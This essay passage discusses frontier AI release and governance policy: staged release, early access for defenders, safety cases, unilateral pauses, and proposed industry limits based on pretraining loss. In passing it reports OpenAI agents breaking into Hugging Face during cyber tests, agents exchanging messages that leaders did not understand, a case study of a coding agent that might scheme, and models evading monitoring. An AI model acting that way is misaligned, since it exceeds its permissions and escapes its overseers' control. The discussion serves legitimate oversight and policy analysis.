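Staged release works for problems that appear early, on a small scale, and where the company can see them. A first group of vetted defenders reveals little about what criminals will try, and a small group may never encounter a fault that appears once in a million uses. Some harms also take time to appear. Someone planning a biological attack might need months between getting help from a model and using it, and by then the company could have opened the model to everyone. A first stage without incidents is therefore only modest evidence that the next one will be safe.

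A defender of staged release could fairly reply that releasing to everyone immediately has the same weaknesses and exposes more people. But the stages have to be long enough to learn from. Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury (2026) argue in *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* that competition is pushing AI into use faster than people can control it. If a company planned to study each stage for six months, a rival would probably be selling a similar model to everyone before the company finished.

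### Giving defenders a head start

Giving defenders access first is meant to let them fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools, whether or not the company learns anything about the model. OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which advances in AI could give defenders a meaningful advantage.

The value of the head start depends on how fast defenders can act on what they find. Open-source maintainers soon fell far behind on repairing the flaws that Mythos Preview found. OpenAI's proposal lists underfunded maintenance, insecure software and weak access controls among the long-standing weaknesses that better AI will not fix by itself, and it calls for governments to require companies and users to secure the systems they control.

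The rule also suits some dangers better than others. Maintainers can sometimes release a software patch within days, but a new vaccine takes far longer, so a few months of early access would help less in defending against a biological weapon.

The company giving defenders a head start can't promise how long it will last, because that depends on its rivals. The head start begins to shrink when anyone releases a comparable model without the restrictions, and Anthropic expected many rivals to have such models within a year.

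### Power and publicity

Critics of restricted access worry about who ends up with the strongest tools. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* makes a general argument against concentrating them, holding that the future is safer if power is "broadly distributed", so that more people can help build society's defences. TechRadar quotes Altman contrasting power held "by a small handful of companies" with power that people hold in a decentralised way.

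Restricted release conflicts with that principle even when the reason for it is good. The company chooses which businesses get a powerful tool, and it has reason to favor large ones, which are easier to vet and can repair their software faster. OpenAI limits its own strongest cyber models to approved users, so it has accepted some concentration in exchange for less misuse. The usual defense of restriction is that equal access would also help attackers. That argument is persuasive for a tool that writes working exploits, but less so the longer the restriction lasts and the less the public knows about how the company chooses its partners.

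Another criticism is that declaring a model too dangerous to sell is good advertising. Jen Weedon's remark that Anthropic's safety talk "doubles as strategy" was a mild version of this. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company's warnings and support for regulation have led people to accuse it of hype and of trying to capture regulators.

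In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also describes how caution helps Anthropic. He recounts asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He says other companies then almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this a "race to the top".

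On this account, cautious companies are supposed to gain a good reputation, so the fact that Anthropic benefits from its warnings doesn't show that they are false. But outsiders should give an announcement little weight until someone else can check it. Mozilla checked much of what Mythos Preview found in Firefox, and the flaws were real. OpenAI released too little about GPT-6.1 Astra for anyone to do the same.

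### Safety cases

Google DeepMind requires a safety case before it releases a model that has reached a critical level. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties the argument in a safety case to the context in which people will use the system. A convincing argument for letting 50 vetted companies use a model does little to justify selling it to the public.

This rule is attractive because the developer, who knows most about the model, has to make the argument and state its assumptions. A reader can then see that the conclusion depends on, for example, a classifier that nobody has tested against skilled attackers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments encourage companies to produce and share such documents, and consider using them to check compliance with future regulation.

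A well-organised argument can still be wrong, and the company that writes it wants to release the model. OpenAI addresses this in its guidelines for training by having a colleague write a dissenting report. A company that insists on a thorough case will also release later than a competitor that accepts a thin one. A legal requirement could remove some of that disadvantage if officials could tell thorough cases from thin ones.

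Another weakness is that the person approving a release may not understand the document. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed making that understanding open to assessment in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026). They argue that a good safety case used to be enough to show that its writers understood the system. Now companies work under more time pressure, and AI can produce documents that look coherent without anyone having thought them through.

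Their method covers four things the decision-maker has to understand:

- the system and the setting in which people will use it
- the argument that it is safe
- the decision, in enough detail to be accountable for the outcome
- why the organisation has framed the decision in that way, and not another

The organisation first writes down why its understanding of these things is good enough. It must show that the safety argument is logically sound, that it rests on evidence and that it fits with what outsiders know, or explain why it doesn't. It must also identify its simplifications and show that they are close enough to the truth for this decision. Barrett and colleagues call such simplifications "felicitous falsehoods", a term they take from the philosopher Catherine Elgin.

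The decision-maker then personally states, "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D". The evidence for this comes from tests of whether they can explain each of the four things, reason about it, predict from it, challenge it and revise their view. In the statement, they must also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two cases. In the first, they worked through the roles at an imaginary robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. The danger was that the agent might scheme, meaning pursue hidden aims. The second was the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which they chose because the uncertainty and the stakes are both extremely high. They found that the method could be applied to both cases, and that looking for gaps in understanding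 led to changes in the decision, the system and the safety argument.

That is encouraging, but nobody has yet taken the tests they designed for decision-makers, so there is no evidence that passing one leads to better decisions. They also expect the understanding needed for a very complex system to be spread across many people and documents, which limits what testing one executive could show.

Still, the method addresses a real failure. An earlier team at OpenAI had reported agents exchanging messages, and the company's leaders didn't know what those reports meant when they handled an outage in July. A requirement to list what they didn't understand might have prompted them to ask. Barrett and colleagues also note that it may be useful to discover that nobody can understand a very advanced AI. The method doesn't specify what a company should do after that discovery, but the company would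 find it hard to approve a release while claiming to understand the risk.

McKee (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, considers the same person but focuses more on power than knowledge. For McKee, control requires a person who can notice serious trouble, contest the decision, shut the system down and undo what it did, and who has something at stake. McKee proposes naming the person behind every consequential decision, and publishing how long a company takes to build a model alongside how long it takes to check one. Outsiders could then at least see whether competition was shortening the checks.

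### Stopping alone

Some critics think none of this is enough while the risks are so poorly understood. Davidmanheim (2026) argues in a comment below the post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that, given the uncertainty and the high risk, the right starting point is "a full stop of all training" until everyone has agreed on rules.

Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that Anthropic can build it safely and would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But he wants the industry to slow down. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment research before models reach critical levels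 could greatly reduce the risk.

His argument addresses what could be learned by waiting, which the hypothetical calculation left out. This is also the part most open to doubt, because more time with capable models should help, but nobody knows whether a year or two would be enough.

A company that stops alone may achieve little, even if it learns a lot. In the earlier example of two companies with equally dangerous models, if one waits while the other releases, the chance of the $1 billion harm stays at about 1 in 100, and the company that waits loses its $1 million. It may also lose the customers and researchers who gave it influence over the industry. Anthropic dropped its general promise not to go ahead without adequate safeguards for this reason.

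The argument has exceptions. A company that is clearly ahead can lower the total risk by waiting, because no rival has an equivalent model yet. Anthropic still promises to delay in this situation and one other. Waiting also removes the danger from a company's own uncontrolled models, whatever its rivals do. If OpenAI had halted its cyber tests in early July, its agents wouldn't have broken into Hugging Face.

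Acting alone can also set a precedent. McKee examined fifty older mechanisms of control and found that almost every one began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. This doesn't show how many similar rules died out, so it is better evidence that one company can start a practice than that others will follow. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leading companies, have each at least slowed down on their own. Lotz (2026) reports on Anthropic's delay in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI describes its pause in training and evaluation as hurting its competitive position.

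### Limits for the whole industry

A shared limit is meant to remove that disadvantage. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that AI companies agree on how far to develop AI until they can better understand and monitor their models. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reports his warning that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027.

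The proposed measure comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The **loss** is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. **Perplexity** is e raised to the power of the loss. Both fall as the model's predictions improve. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from pretraining, so companies could use the measure to compare their models. He published OpenAI's figures, although they help competitors see where the company stands.

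Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity (the loss) reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. If the figures use natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of about 2, so the model typically gives the right next piece of text a probability of about one half. He admits that he doesn't know what the new capabilities will be and that companies may not be testing for them. The main advantage of a limit on loss over a capability threshold is that nobody has to name the danger in advance. Developers would stop at an agreed loss until they reached a concrete milestone, such as a replacement for the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

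OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* followed on 30 November. In it, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change as confidence in safety grew and people's abilities improved. Altman had linked the proposal to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which AI companies agreed to establish safety standards.

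On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but thought loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) gives the details.

First, loss misses everything a model learns after pretraining through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's general scale of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, yet scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's own figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's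 level would have allowed nearly all the progress in between.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thinks most other measures are easier to game. Kaplan's third objection is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

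Comparing companies is another problem. Models read text in small pieces, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split each word into more pieces. Each piece is then easier to predict, so an unadjusted comparison would make Anthropic look closer to the limit than OpenAI. OpenAI staff answered that adjusting for this isn't hard.

These objections are strong against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki did not propose one. He wrote of perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan would add a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Mowshowitz finds the measure useful despite its gaps, and Ajeya Cotra of METR calls it a natural one for setting limits. The two companies now seem to agree more about what to measure than about the level at which to stop.

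A limit also needs enforcement, because each company would gain by quietly exceeding it while the others held back. Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside every frontier company with access like an employee's, as banking supervisors sometimes have, and Anthropic has begun doing this. He also wants legislation to require such evaluators and limit how fast AI can improve itself. Some agreements between competitors would be legally difficult without the government's help. Chinese developers would also have to join or stay far enough behind, and Amodei favours both talks with China and continued controls on chip exports.

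Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, doubts that limiting individual models is the right approach. Researchers would keep finding better training methods while the limit held, so progress could jump as soon as someone broke it or stole the methods. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use, or require them to wait before deploying new models.

Critics also disagree about what would happen when developers reached a limit. Downes (2026) argues in *People must remain in control of the future* that OpenAI's proposal is a fancy way of saying "there are no limits", because the limits move as companies show that their safeguards are sufficient. Stein-Perlman has the opposite worry, that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that continuing is safe, or is likely to find out soon. OpenAI has not yet said exactly where the first limit would be or what developers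 would have to show to pass it.
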